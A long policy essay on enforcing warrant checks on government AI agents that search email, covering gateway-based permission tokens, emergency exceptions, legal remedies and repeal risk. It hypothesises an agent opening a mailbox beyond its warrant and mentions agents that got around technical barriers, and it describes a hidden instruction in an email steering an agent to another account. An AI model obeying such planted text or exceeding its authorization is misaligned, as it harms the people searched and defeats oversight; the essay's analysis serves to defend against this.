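Such failures are worse when an agent has more access than it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent can typically use all of its tools, whether or not the current task requires them. It recommends giving each agent only the access it needs, but says that writing a policy to define that access is an unsolved problem. A warrant solves part of that problem, because a judge has already written down what the agent may search.

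Several recent designs for commercial agents could enforce those limits. In *AgentCap* (2026), a policy engine, which applies fixed access rules, decides whether to issue a digital permission token, and a gateway verifies the token before the agent's action runs. Applied to the email search, it could work in three steps:

1. The agent asks to open Moran's account and gives the warrant number.
2. The policy engine runs the rule above. If the request passes, it issues a token for that account and those dates.
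3. The gateway verifies the token, uses its own access key and returns only the permitted messages.

AgentCap doesn't rely on the agent's description of its own intentions. It can also require that important details come from a trusted source. Suppose one of Moran's messages contained a hidden instruction for the agent to open his sister's account. The gateway would reject the request because the account name didn't come from the warrant.

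The permission has to be narrow. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a payment tool. If a rule only allows an agent to send money, the agent can still send it to anyone. Permission to "open mailboxes" would similarly be far too broad.

Language models can still help if they don't make the final decision. In *ActGov* (2026), a model can describe a situation using a fixed set of values, such as whether a message is private, and ordinary rules then determine whether the action may proceed. A wrong description can still lead to a wrong decision, but an inspector can see which value caused it. *PolicyGuide* (2026) blocks an agent from changing records until tools confirm every stated condition. To reduce false refusals, it also instructs the supervising software not to invent conditions.

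| | Check inside the model | Check in a gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces or retrains the model | The check may disappear | The check remains |
| Text in a mailbox misleads the agent | The agent may skip the check | The gateway still compares the request with the warrant |
| The request is unusual or vague | The model can ask questions or notice a suspicious purpose | The gateway handles only what its rules cover |
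| The agent misuses messages it lawfully obtained | The model may refuse | The gateway can't see this unless later actions also pass through it |
| Who can turn the check off | Anyone who can alter the model or its instructions | Anyone who controls the gateway |

The gateway is the better place for the mandatory check, and training the model to follow the law is a useful addition. For example, an agent trained this way could refuse to use lawfully obtained emails for blackmail, a misuse the warrant rule would never detect.

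A gateway works only if there is no other way to reach the data. The FBI's filter let agents single out Americans without triggering the search rules, and a gateway could have the same gap if its designers overlooked a tool that can reach the data. Some of the agents in the 2026 incidents also got around technical barriers. The access key should therefore work only from the gateway.

The agency also shouldn't control the gateway alone, because its leaders could order staff to turn off the check. The court could run the policy engine and issue the tokens, and the email provider could run the gateway. An official who wanted to read Moran's messages without a warrant would then need help from someone outside the agency.

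## Emergency exceptions

Suppose instead that the email suspect has kidnapped a child, and his messages may reveal where he is holding the child. The investigator tells the AI that there is no time to wait for a judge.

Nearly every law that requires officials to get approval before acting has an exception for emergencies. Even the ACLU of Massachusetts (2023), a critic of police surveillance, included one when it asked legislators to require a warrant for facial recognition searches. But the official who wants to act can usually declare the emergency too, as the president does under the Insurrection Act. Some exceptions, such as the Pentagon's waiver for autonomous weapons, never require a later review.

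### What officials may do first

Some exceptions only postpone approval, while others remove the need for it.

| Rule | Trigger | Who declares it | Deadline for later approval | If approval is refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA emergency order | No time to get a court order, and the facts would support one | The Attorney General | Apply within 7 days | Surveillance stops; the government can't use the results in any proceeding, and can rarely use information about Americans at all |
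| EU, live identification | Getting approval first is objectively impossible | The police | Ask within 24 hours | Police stop and delete the data and results |
| EU, recorded footage (from December 2027) | None needed | The police | Ask within 48 hours | Police stop and delete the linked personal data |
| Montana, facial recognition | Imminent threat to a person | The police | Get a warrant within 24 hours | Police stop using the technology |
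| Massachusetts, facial recognition | Reasonable belief in an emergency with a substantial risk of harm | The police | None | Nobody is asked |
| Washington State, live facial recognition | "Exigent circumstances" | The agency | None in the section that creates the exception | Nobody is asked |
| Fourth Amendment, exigent circumstances | Reasonable belief that waiting would endanger someone, let a suspect escape or lose evidence | The officer | None | A court may exclude the evidence if a defendant objects |
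| Antideficiency Act | Imminent threat to human life or property | The agency, with advice from OMB and lawyers | None | GAO may find a violation, often years later |

FISA's exception is one of the strictest. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*, the Attorney General can authorize an emergency wiretap before a court approves it, but must tell a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. The Attorney General must still have facts that would justify an ordinary order. The same deadline applies to physical searches. If the judge refuses the order, the Attorney General can still approve the use of information about an American that points to a threat of death or serious injury. The Attorney General, who declared the emergency, also assesses whether officials have obeyed the limits on using the rest.

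The European deadlines are looser than they look. Police have 24 hours to ask for approval of live identification, but the EU rule sets no deadline for the court's answer. They must explain why they couldn't ask earlier and keep the use to the "absolute minimum necessary," according to the European Commission. Article 26 doesn't require any urgency for searches of recorded footage, so its 48-hour rule isn't really an emergency exception. Police could search first and ask for approval two days later, even if a judge was available beforehand.

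For emergency searches, Montana requires police to obtain a warrant within 24 hours, and the Montana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology by law enforcement* requires them to stop if the judge refuses. But a face search takes seconds, so it may already be over by then. A separate section of the Montana Code (2023) requires police to delete data from unlawful searches and bars its use as evidence. It's unclear whether that section covers a search that police ran in a real emergency but a judge later declined to approve.

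Exigent circumstances are the broadest exception that could allow an email search without a warrant. Anyone can delete a mailbox in moments, so an investigator could claim in almost every case that evidence was about to disappear. Federal law already offers a better option, which is to order the email provider to preserve a copy of the account for 90 days while the government seeks a warrant. An AI agent could send that order immediately without reading any messages. This would protect the evidence, but it would not address an emergency such as a child's kidnapping.

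### How often officials use these powers

Figures on emergency exceptions are scarce. The best come from Massachusetts, where the law requires police to write down why they couldn't wait but doesn't require a judge to review the explanation afterwards.

The Massachusetts Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2023) says the State Police received 14 requests for facial recognition searches between September 2022 and October 2023, four of them as emergencies. One was to identify an unresponsive jogger, and another concerned a missing child in a sex trafficking case. The third was to identify someone who had died, which the law allows without an emergency. The fourth was for identity fraud and larceny by check. The published list may leave out some danger in that case, but check fraud is not an obvious reason to search without a judge's approval.

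For the next year, the Massachusetts Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2024) counts 45 requests, of which 37 had court orders and seven were "exigent," leaving one unexplained. The accompanying list has eight searches without an order, seven to identify dead people and one about a fraudulent license. None was clearly an emergency. Police apparently weren't using the exception to avoid judges on any large scale, but the state wasn't classifying the exceptions correctly.

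Washington State judges' yearly reports under the Revised Code of Washington's *Disclosure to criminal defendants* cover only warrants, so they would omit any emergency search that never went before a judge.

FISA's emergency power has grown. Congress originally gave the Attorney General 24 hours to apply to the court, then extended the deadline to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. By early 2003, Attorney General John Ashcroft had signed more than 170 emergency orders, about three times as many as his predecessors had signed in 23 years. The September 11 attacks explain much of that increase, so it isn't evidence of abuse. The Attorney General must still report the number of emergency physical searches to congressional committees twice a year, but recent totals don't appear to be public.

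There seem to be no public figures on how often judges refuse approval after an emergency search, under FISA or any of the other rules. This is a serious gap, because outsiders would need at least the refusal rate to begin judging whether officials misuse the power. The rate alone would not settle the question, since a low one could mean either that misuse is rare or that judges are reluctant to condemn a search that has already happened.

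### Emergencies that last for decades

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was supposed to stop presidents from keeping emergency powers indefinitely. When Congress began studying the problem in the early 1970s, four declared emergencies were still in force, the oldest dating from the bank failures of 1933. Under the Act, an emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, and each house of Congress is supposed to meet every six months to consider ending it.

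The expiry date has had little effect because the president can renew an emergency by publishing a notice. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but the emergency was still in force more than 44 years later. It is hard to call something that has lasted this long an emergency, though each renewal may have had a reason, since the declaration supports sanctions that later presidents wanted to keep.

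Congress also lost its easiest way to intervene. The Act originally let both houses end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that this kind of legislative veto was unconstitutional, and Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019, Congress voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to build a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and both attempts to override him failed.

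Software that looked up these declarations would have found a valid document every time. It could have confirmed that the president had signed each renewal, but not that the situation was still urgent.

Under a wartime provision in FISA, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Use of information* (2023), the President may, without a court order, authorize devices that record whom someone calls for up to 15 days after Congress declares war. Congress added this provision in 1998 and hasn't declared war since 1942, so the exception has never applied. A program can easily check whether Congress has declared war, and the executive branch, which benefits from the exception, can't trigger it alone. Few emergencies can wait for a vote in Congress, but the same principle would work with approval from a judge on call.

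### A claim the software can't test

An AI agent that is told "a child will die" usually cannot find out whether it is true. It could look for a missing person report or a recording of an emergency call, but those would show only that someone had reported a kidnapping, not that a particular suspect was involved or that reading his email would help.

People are also bad at checking claims of an emergency under pressure. US law lets email providers hand over messages without a warrant if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that hackers posing as police officers had sent forged emergency requests to Apple and Meta the year before, and that both companies gave them customer data. The companies' staff had good reason to be suspicious of strangers, but refusing a real request could have led to someone's death. An AI agent trained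 to weigh the same risks would probably accept a forged request too.

A claim of emergency could come from a hidden instruction in one of the suspect's messages rather than from the investigator. The gateway should therefore accept a declaration only from a named official who has logged in separately, never from text that the agent has read or written.

Software can then check who declared the emergency, whether that person had the power to declare it, which account the declaration covers, when it expires and how many searches have followed, but not whether there is actually an emergency.

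### A day's grace for an AI agent

Legislators set deadlines such as 24 hours with human officers in mind. An investigator who needed half an hour to search a mailbox could search at most 48 in that time, while an AI agent that needed 20 seconds for each could search 4,320.

The agent would not run out of people to search. If each mailbox leads to 20 new contacts, it searches the suspected kidnapper's mailbox, then those of his 20 contacts, then those of their 400 contacts. It finishes these 421 mailboxes in about two hours and 20 minutes and spends the rest of the day searching 3,899 people three steps removed from him, most of whom have probably never heard of him.

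The next morning a judge receives the request for approval. Judges in the Utah study spent a median of three minutes on a warrant application. If she spent that long on each mailbox, reviewing the searches would take 216 hours, so she would more likely approve or reject them as a group. Under a rule like the EU's, the agent could keep searching until she decided. If that took two more days, the total would reach 12,960 mailboxes.

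These speeds are invented, and the number of searches matters more here than the number of hours. A well-drafted rule would block much of this. FISA's emergency power requires facts about each target, so it wouldn't cover the kidnapper's contacts just because he wrote to them. But a mandate that let an agent open "any account necessary to respond to the emergency" would leave the agent or the investigator to decide what was necessary.

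### Ways to limit emergency use

A cap on searches is the most direct fix. The investigator could name up to ten accounts, and the gateway would block an eleventh until a judge had reviewed the first ten. The agent would reach the cap in 200 seconds, so a judge would have to be on call. A cap chosen in advance will sometimes be wrong. If 15 people were planning a bombing, for example, the judge could raise it for that case. The cap should apply to the whole incident, because otherwise ten investigators could each declare the same emergency and search 100 accounts in total.

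The mandate could also require a second approver, such as a duty lawyer who isn't working on the case. This would stop an investigator from inventing an emergency alone. However, the lawyer works for the same agency, hears the same alarming account, has even less time to check it, and might be hard to reach at night. A second approver is therefore more useful for extending an emergency search than for starting one.

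Automatic notice to a court wouldn't delay an emergency search, because the gateway could send the declaration to a judge as it opened the first mailbox, much as FISA requires the Attorney General to do. The Massachusetts General Court's *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (2025), a bill that a House committee endorsed in October 2025, would give police 48 hours after they get the results to file a sworn statement with a court. It doesn't require the court to approve the search or respond, so a clerk could file hundreds of these statements without anyone reading them. Notice would help more if the judge had to rule on the search.

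The agent's access should expire automatically too, perhaps after six hours. A kidnapping can last longer than that, and losing access in the middle of a rescue would be dangerous, so the gateway could warn the investigator an hour ahead. Only a judge should be able to grant more time. If the investigator could renew her own emergency, the expiry date would have little effect, as has happened under the National Emergencies Act, which lets presidents renew the emergencies they declare.

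Deleting data after a judge refuses approval is harder for an AI agent than for a camera. The EU's rule covers the results of live identification as well as the images, but an agent may have already put its findings into summaries, suspect lists and instructions to other agents, and investigators may remember what they read. Deletion could also destroy proof of an illegal search, or a message that would clear an innocent person. The gateway could keep everything from an emergency search in a separate store until the judge rules. If she refuses, the agency would lose access, and the court would keep a sealed copy and the log.

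### When waiting costs lives

One argument against these limits is that any of them could fail during an emergency. A login could break, a judge might not answer, or the software could count two names for one account as two searches. A court can at least exclude the results of an unlawful search, but a child's death is permanent. The Massachusetts request about the unresponsive jogger came in at 7:30 on a December evening, and few people would want a detective to spend that evening writing a sworn statement. On this view, the law should trust officials during the emergency and punish the ones who lie.

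This is a strong argument for letting the first search go ahead on an official's word, but a much weaker one for the four-thousandth. With a cap on searches, immediate notice and a short expiry, the agent could open the kidnapper's mailbox as quickly as it would with no rule. The investigator would face a delay only when trying to search more widely, and by then a judge could already be reading the declaration.

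The argument for searching without a judge's approval also gets weaker as courts issue warrants faster. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), the Supreme Court refused to treat every drunk-driving blood test as an emergency, partly because officers in many states could get warrants by phone or email. The Utah judges' three minutes covered only the review, and an officer still has to write the application and wait for the judge to open it. An AI agent could draft that application while it searched the first mailbox.

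## What happens when government AI acts without authority

When an AI agent searches someone's email without a valid warrant or a real emergency, US law offers six main ways to respond. Courts and legislators designed them for human officers, and several work badly when software makes the mistake.

Suppose the agent investigating Moran for fraud has a warrant for his account but also opens his sister's without one. She has done nothing wrong, but some of her messages incriminate him.

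| Route | Who can use it | What they must prove | What often defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of evidence | A defendant whose own privacy the search violated | The search had no valid warrant and fell under no exception | Police relied on a warrant or a record in good faith |
| Civil rights suit under Section 1983 | Anyone whose federal rights a state or local officer violated | The officer used state power to violate those rights | Qualified immunity |
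| *Bivens* suit | The victim of a federal officer | A constitutional violation like one of three the Supreme Court has accepted | Any meaningful difference from those three cases |
| Federal Tort Claims Act | Anyone a federal employee injures on the job | A wrong under state law, such as negligence | The employee was exercising discretion |
| Order against the agency | Someone whom the agency's action harms | The action was unlawful | Lack of standing, or state secrets |
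| Criminal charges | Prosecutors only | An official willfully violated someone's rights | No official had that intent |

### Keeping the evidence out of court

Excluding the evidence doesn't help Moran's sister, because nobody is prosecuting her. Moran is on trial, but he generally can't object to a search of someone else's account. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), a private investigator working with the tax authority took a banker's briefcase, and agents copied the documents inside. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the documents against one of the bank's customers because the briefcase wasn't his. An AI agent could exploit this rule on a large scale by searching the mailboxes of a suspect's friends and relatives instead of the suspect's.

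Moran could object if the agent had read messages outside the dates in his own warrant. Prosecutors might then argue that the investigator acted in good faith. Since 1984, courts have generally admitted evidence that police found by reasonably relying on a warrant that later turned out to be invalid. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court's majority left open whether this good-faith exception covered the location data, but Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that "not one iota" of the majority's opinion would affect the outcome. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the exception will almost certainly apply.

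Good faith can also excuse reliance on a faulty record. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers arrested a man on a warrant that a neighboring county had withdrawn five months earlier but left in its computer. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the drugs and gun the officers found, because the error was isolated carelessness. An investigator whose screen wrongly showed "warrant confirmed" would make the same argument. That argument should weaken once the agency knows its software keeps making the error, since the Court suggested it might treat reckless or systemic mistakes differently.

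### Suing the officer

If the investigator works for a state or city, Moran's sister can sue under Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute. She doesn't have to prove malice, but she has to overcome qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a clearly established right. The investigator could argue that she reasonably relied on the system and that no earlier case dealt with one like it. She could also argue that she isn't liable because the agent opened the second account by itself, and officials are liable only for their own conduct. A city is liable only if its own policy, custom or failure to train staff caused the violation.

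Section 1983 doesn't cover federal officers, as Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog's *Supreme Court says excessive force victim cannot sue federal jailers* (2025) explains. A victim who sues them has to rely on *Bivens* (1971), in which the Supreme Court allowed a man to seek damages from federal agents who had searched his home without a warrant. The Court has since made such suits very hard to bring, even over something as seemingly similar as an unauthorized email search.

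Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldey v. Fields* (2025), a judge must first ask whether the case differs "in a meaningful way" from the three in which the Court has allowed damages. If it does, the judge asks whether there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to decide whether people should be able to sue. Since 1980, the Court has refused more than ten times to extend *Bivens*. In *Goldey*, it rejected a suit by a prisoner who said guards had beaten him in solitary confinement, partly because he had other ways to complain. Those alternatives count against a suit even if they are less effective than damages. Software searching a mailbox probably differs enough from agents searching a home for a judge to dismiss the case.

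### The GPS device and the wrong house

Moran's sister could also sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act. A recent case shows how courts may treat officials who rely on technology. In 2017, FBI agents looking for suspected gang members near Atlanta followed a GPS device to the wrong address. They broke down the Martin family's door, set off a flash-bang grenade, and held people at gunpoint. One agent noticed the mistake when he saw the address on some mail.

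The appeals court gave the agents qualified immunity, according to the Federalist Society. It also rejected the family's claims against the government, partly because the agents had used discretion in preparing for the raid. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously told the appeals court to reconsider. The Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) explains that the government can't avoid liability, the justices held, just because its officers were furthering federal policy and obeying federal law. The justices did not decide whether the exception for discretionary acts covers a raid on the wrong house.

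Justice Sonia Sotomayor doubted that using a personal GPS and not checking the house number involved a policy judgment, SCOTUSblog reports. *Federal Tort Claims Act*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, calls the ruling "vanishingly narrow" and predicts that lower courts will remain confused. The case still appeared to be pending in August 2026, nine years after the raid, according to the Institute for Justice's *Martin v. United States*.

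An authorization mandate would help people in this position. According to the American Constitution Society (2025), the unresolved question is whether the exception protects conduct that no federal law or policy directly prescribes. If a statute required the check, officials would have no discretion to run the agent without it. Moran's sister would still have to identify an employee at fault, since the Act covers the wrongs of federal employees, not of software or independent contractors. She would also need to show an injury that state law recognizes, which may be difficult if the agent only read her messages.

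### Ordering the agency to stop

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside unlawful agency action, but it can't award damages. The best target for a lawsuit would probably be the agency's decision to use an AI agent that doesn't check for warrants, because a single search may not count as a final action that a court can review.

The person suing needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the agency caused and a court can remedy. To stop future searches, she must also show that another is likely. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and activists challenged Section 702 and lost 5–4 because they couldn't show that the government would collect their messages. The citizens who challenged Army surveillance in *Laird v. Tatum* had a similar problem.

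Moran's sister may never learn about the first search. An agent that reads a mailbox leaves no physical sign of entry, and a court can forbid an email provider to tell its customer about a warrant. The agency's log would be proof of the search, but she has no reason to ask for it.

Even with evidence, she could lose if the search involved intelligence work. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence that could harm national security, and judges sometimes dismiss a whole case because of it. In 2021, a federal appeals court accepted that Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, had enough evidence of standing to pursue its challenge to National Security Agency surveillance. The court dismissed the case anyway because the government couldn't defend itself without revealing secrets.

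If someone sued over an AI agent's search of her account and won, the order might protect only her. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal judges probably have no power to issue universal injunctions, which block a policy even for people who haven't sued. This limit matters more with software, because an agency could set the agent to skip her account while it keeps searching everyone else's. The Court left class actions available, and it did not decide whether judges may still set aside an agency's policy for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act.

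### Crimes without a criminal

The federal crime of violating someone's constitutional rights requires an official to act willfully. An investigator who knows there is no warrant and tells the AI agent to open the account could be guilty. But an investigator who told the agent to "find everything relevant to Moran" may never have thought about his sister. The agent's search of her account could then go unpunished, even though the same search would be a crime if an officer did it knowing it was unlawful.

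The victim can't bring the charge herself either. For a federal search, the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and it may also employ the investigator.

### What Robert Williams won in Detroit

A civil rights suit can achieve a lot when the victim knows what happened. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over a watch theft after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driver's license photo to the store's security footage. They held him for about 30 hours. He learned how they had identified him because a detective said during questioning that the computer must have been wrong.

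Detroit police had a warrant to arrest Williams. He alleged that a detective had obtained it by leaving important facts out of the application, and that the city had no policy on facial recognition and hadn't trained officers in its dangers, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. A program that checked only for a genuine warrant would have allowed the arrest.

The city settled in June 2024 without admitting liability. It agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as reported by White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) sets out the other terms:

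- Police can't arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed by a lineup. They need other reliable evidence.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on each match before investigators receive it.
- Any request for a warrant against a person named in a match must include a report on the match, with the original image and anything that makes the result less reliable.
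- The department had to audit arrests and arrest warrants that followed matches between February 2017 and August 2023, and tell prosecutors about those without independent evidence.
- The court can enforce the agreement for four years, during which the department can't weaken these protections.

The new police rules also require human examiners to check authorization. Examiners must reject a request that doesn't name the officer or that involves any crime other than a serious violent crime or first-degree home invasion. They would have to refuse a search like the one for Williams, because shoplifting doesn't qualify. An officer who breaks the rules faces dismissal.

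These terms are unusually strong, and a payment alone would have achieved much less. But they came more than four years after the arrest, and the court can enforce them only until June 2028.

### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software repeated one unlawful decision many times. The government used the scheme from 2015 to 2019 to find people it had supposedly overpaid in social security. It was simple automation rather than modern AI.

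The method took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then earned nothing and received benefits in the second half, the program would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight. It would then calculate that she had A$13,000 of unreported income while on benefits, although she had reported everything correctly.

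Australian law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so average earnings couldn't prove a debt. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the first settlement in 2021, found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The New Daily (2026) reports that some people went without food and some took their own lives.

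A public inquiry, the Royal Commission, called the robodebt scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal," as quoted in InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025). The commission also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that its way of averaging income didn't fit the law.

Under the first settlement, the government refunded or canceled the debts and paid about A$112 million more. That settlement didn't account for evidence the Royal Commission later uncovered, according to SBS, and the victims' lawyers appealed. On June 23, 2026, a court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million: A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs, and up to A$60 million to run the payments. About 125,000 people registered, so the compensation averages about A$3,800 per person. Services Australia's *New robodebt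 class action settlement* says the lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but individually assessed payments won't start until mid-2028.

Someone with a false debt from 2016 could therefore wait 12 years for full compensation. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it collected, but taxpayers, rather than the officials who ignored the legal advice, bear that cost.

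A simple check could have prevented most of this. Before sending a demand, the software could have looked for a payslip or bank record for each fortnight and stopped if any was missing. But the law would have had to specify that evidence, because otherwise a department that wanted to use averages could have written a check that accepted them.

### When a supplier certifies a broken check

If the agency bought the agent, the supplier may have certified that the agent always checks for a warrant. A supplier that knowingly made a false certification to get government money could be liable under the False Claims Act for three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. The government or a whistleblower can sue, and the whistleblower receives a share of any money recovered. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new cases in fiscal year 2025, according to Mondaq.

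Suppose the supplier sent twelve monthly bills of $100,000 for an agent whose check didn't work. If a court considered the agent worthless to the agency, damages would be $3.6 million before penalties. The government would have to prove that the supplier knew about the fault, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly ignored the risk.

The closest precedent is a 2025 settlement in which Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over gene sequencing machines it sold to federal agencies between 2016 and 2023. The government alleged that the machines' software had security flaws and that the company falsely claimed to meet cybersecurity standards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illumina, DOJ Reach $9.8 Million False Claims Act Settlement* (2025). A false claim about an AI system's authorization check could lead to a similar case, though a settlement doesn't establish how a court would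 rule.

Suppliers reasonably complain that they may not control the model inside their product. Mondaq gives the example of a 200-person company that builds on a larger firm's model and can't verify what it has to certify. But a company that sells an authorization check can test the finished product. MeriTalk reports that GSA's clause also requires contractors to report a material violation within 72 hours of learning about it. A supplier that found the fault and kept billing would have trouble claiming it didn't know.

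The false certification must also be material, meaning that it could affect the government's decision to pay. Mondaq suggests that OMB called its terms on political neutrality "material" to help establish this. But if officials know that an authorization check is broken and keep paying, the supplier can argue that the check was not material. Any money recovered goes to the government and the whistleblower, not to the person whose email the agent read.

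### Blocking a search or paying for it later

In the earlier hypothetical, a checker stopped 4,750 of 5,000 unauthorized requests a year. Suppose the agency relied on lawsuits instead. All 5,000 searches would happen, and if one in ten of the people searched found out and half of those won, only 250 would receive anything.

Fines and prison work better against people who plan an illegal search than against faulty software, but only if someone enforces them. Officials have faced little punishment under the Antideficiency Act, and EU countries can decide not to let regulators fine their police.

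Remedies are still needed alongside blocking because the checker misses 250 searches. Blocking could make some of those cases harder to win, since the investigator can say that the system approved the search. But if the system refused and she overrode it, the log would be strong evidence that she acted knowingly.

A statute could deal with the first problem by making the agency liable for any unauthorized search, whoever was at fault. The investigator could keep her immunity if she had honestly relied on the check.

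### Fixed damages, notice and inspectors

Congress could set a fixed payment for each unauthorized search. Federal law already lets people sue the United States for willful violations of the statute that protects stored email, with minimum damages of $10,000. The award comes from a government fund, which the responsible agency must then repay from its own budget. A law written for AI agents should drop the willfulness requirement because it excludes most software errors.

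The law should also let victims recover damages without proving a financial loss. The Privacy Act provides at least $1,000 to people harmed by certain willful violations, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Doe v. Chao* (2004) that they must first prove actual damages. Few people could do that after an AI agent silently read their email.

Fixed damages add up quickly when software makes the same mistake many times. At $10,000 per mailbox, the 4,320 mailboxes that the emergency agent could open in a day would cost $43.2 million. This would give agencies a good reason to test their software, but a single bug could cost more than an agency could pay. Congress might set a lower payment for accidents and keep the full amount for searches that someone knew were unauthorized.

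People who never learn of a search can't sue for damages, so notice is probably the most important reform. Wiretap law already requires courts to notify the people named in a wiretap order, usually within 90 days after it ends, though a judge can postpone this. A similar rule could require the agency to notify anyone whose account an AI agent opened without a matching warrant. A judge could delay the notice if it would endanger an investigation, but the agency shouldn't be able to delay it alone. The notice would give Moran's sister the proof she needs for standing.

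Inspectors general can help where secrecy makes notice impossible. They can examine classified records and don't need standing. A mandate could give them direct access to the authorization logs, so they wouldn't have to ask the agency to hand over records of its own violations. But they can only investigate and recommend changes, and the FBI rejected the Justice Department inspector general's request to record refused searches. Presidents can also remove inspectors. Donald Trump fired more than a dozen in January 2025 without giving Congress the required notice, and a judge ruled the firings illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors. The logs should therefore also be available to a court or GAO, which the President doesn't control.

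## Protecting a mandate from repeal

Fixed damages and notice help only while the laws that provide them stay in force. If Congress requires the warrant check by statute, a later Congress can repeal that statute, and the first Congress has no reliable legal way to prevent it.

### Why one legislature can't bind the next

American courts treat the rule that one legislature cannot bind the next as a constitutional principle. In the nineteenth century, Ohio passed a law that "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat, but later moved the seat to Youngstown. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), the Supreme Court allowed the move because each legislature has the same power over public matters as the one before it.

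In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue for abandoning the principle that a legislature cannot bind its successors. They imagine a statute that bans bicycles from a park and adds that only a two-thirds majority may lift the ban. A simple majority might try to repeal the two-thirds requirement first and then the ban, but the drafters can prevent this by applying the requirement to its own repeal. Posner and Vermeule think such rules can be useful, partly because lawmakers who expect to give in to pressure can protect a decision from themselves. For example, lawmakers who support an authorization mandate in a calm year might drop it the week after a terrorist attack.

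One argument for letting a legislature bind its successors is that every legislature already constrains the next one to some extent. For example, instead of banning bicycles from a park, a legislature could replace the concrete paths with gravel. A later majority would have to pay to repave them, yet nobody would call the gravel unconstitutional. However, a later majority that cared enough about cycling could repave the paths by an ordinary vote, while a ban that took a two-thirds vote to repeal would block it however much it was willing to pay.

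In *Symmetric Entrenchment*, Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) reply that the original meaning of the Constitution forbids entrenchment, and that allowing it would essentially let Congress amend the Constitution by majority vote. They also argue that a rule that takes a supermajority to repeal should generally need the same supermajority to pass. This would stop a narrow majority from locking in its preferences just before it loses power.

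Some mainstream scholars accept entrenchment. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013), which discusses the Senate's rules, lists a former Senate parliamentarian and the Justice Department's chief legal adviser at the time among those who rejected the case against entrenchment. But courts would probably follow the traditional principle against entrenchment, so a clause requiring two-thirds of Congress to repeal an authorization mandate would be of little use.

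### How long real rules have lasted

| Rule | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Posse Comitatus Act | Since 1878 | Congress extended it to more of the armed forces, most recently in 2021 |
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | Since 2012 | The Pentagon revised it in 2023, and President Trump ordered a rewrite in 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 on AI | October 2023 to January 2025 | President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office |
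| Budget office memorandum M-24-10 | March 2024 to April 2025 | The budget office replaced it but kept many of its practices |
| Virginia's limit on police facial recognition | 2021 to 2022 | The legislature replaced it with a list of permitted uses |

Orders and memoranda are easier to undo than statutes. That explains much of the table, and it is why some senators want to put limits on autonomous weapons into law. But it doesn't explain the Virginia case, where the limit was a statute.

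Virginia's 2021 law barred local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition without express authorization. Lawmakers from both parties supported it, according to the ACLU of Virginia. A year later, 54 delegates and 27 senators, again from both parties, voted for a bill letting police use the technology for purposes such as identifying crime victims and witnesses. The bill requires the software to score at least 98% for accuracy (Plural, *SB 741*, 2022). Senator Scott Surovell, a sponsor, said it would help police "not only solve, but prosecute crime more efficiently" (Governing, 2022).

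Opponents also came from both parties. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that Senator Ryan McDougle, a Republican, found the bill not restrictive enough, while Delegate Marcia Price, a Democrat, cited the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. The ACLU of Virginia objected that police would not need a warrant.

Virginia lawmakers had viewed the 2021 facial recognition law as temporary before they replaced it, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*. The new law also covered the state police, which the old one did not. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) calls the replacement the strictest law of its kind in the country, but the association represents companies that sell security technology.

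Political support probably matters as much as legal form. Virginia's police could explain what they would gain from facial recognition, but the people it might wrongly identify didn't know they would be affected. The Posse Comitatus Act has stronger support, since the armed forces train their members to follow it. The Act may also have lasted because presidents can use the Insurrection Act instead of asking Congress for a repeal. A rule's survival therefore doesn't prove that it is strict. Five rules are too few to settle what protects a mandate from repeal.

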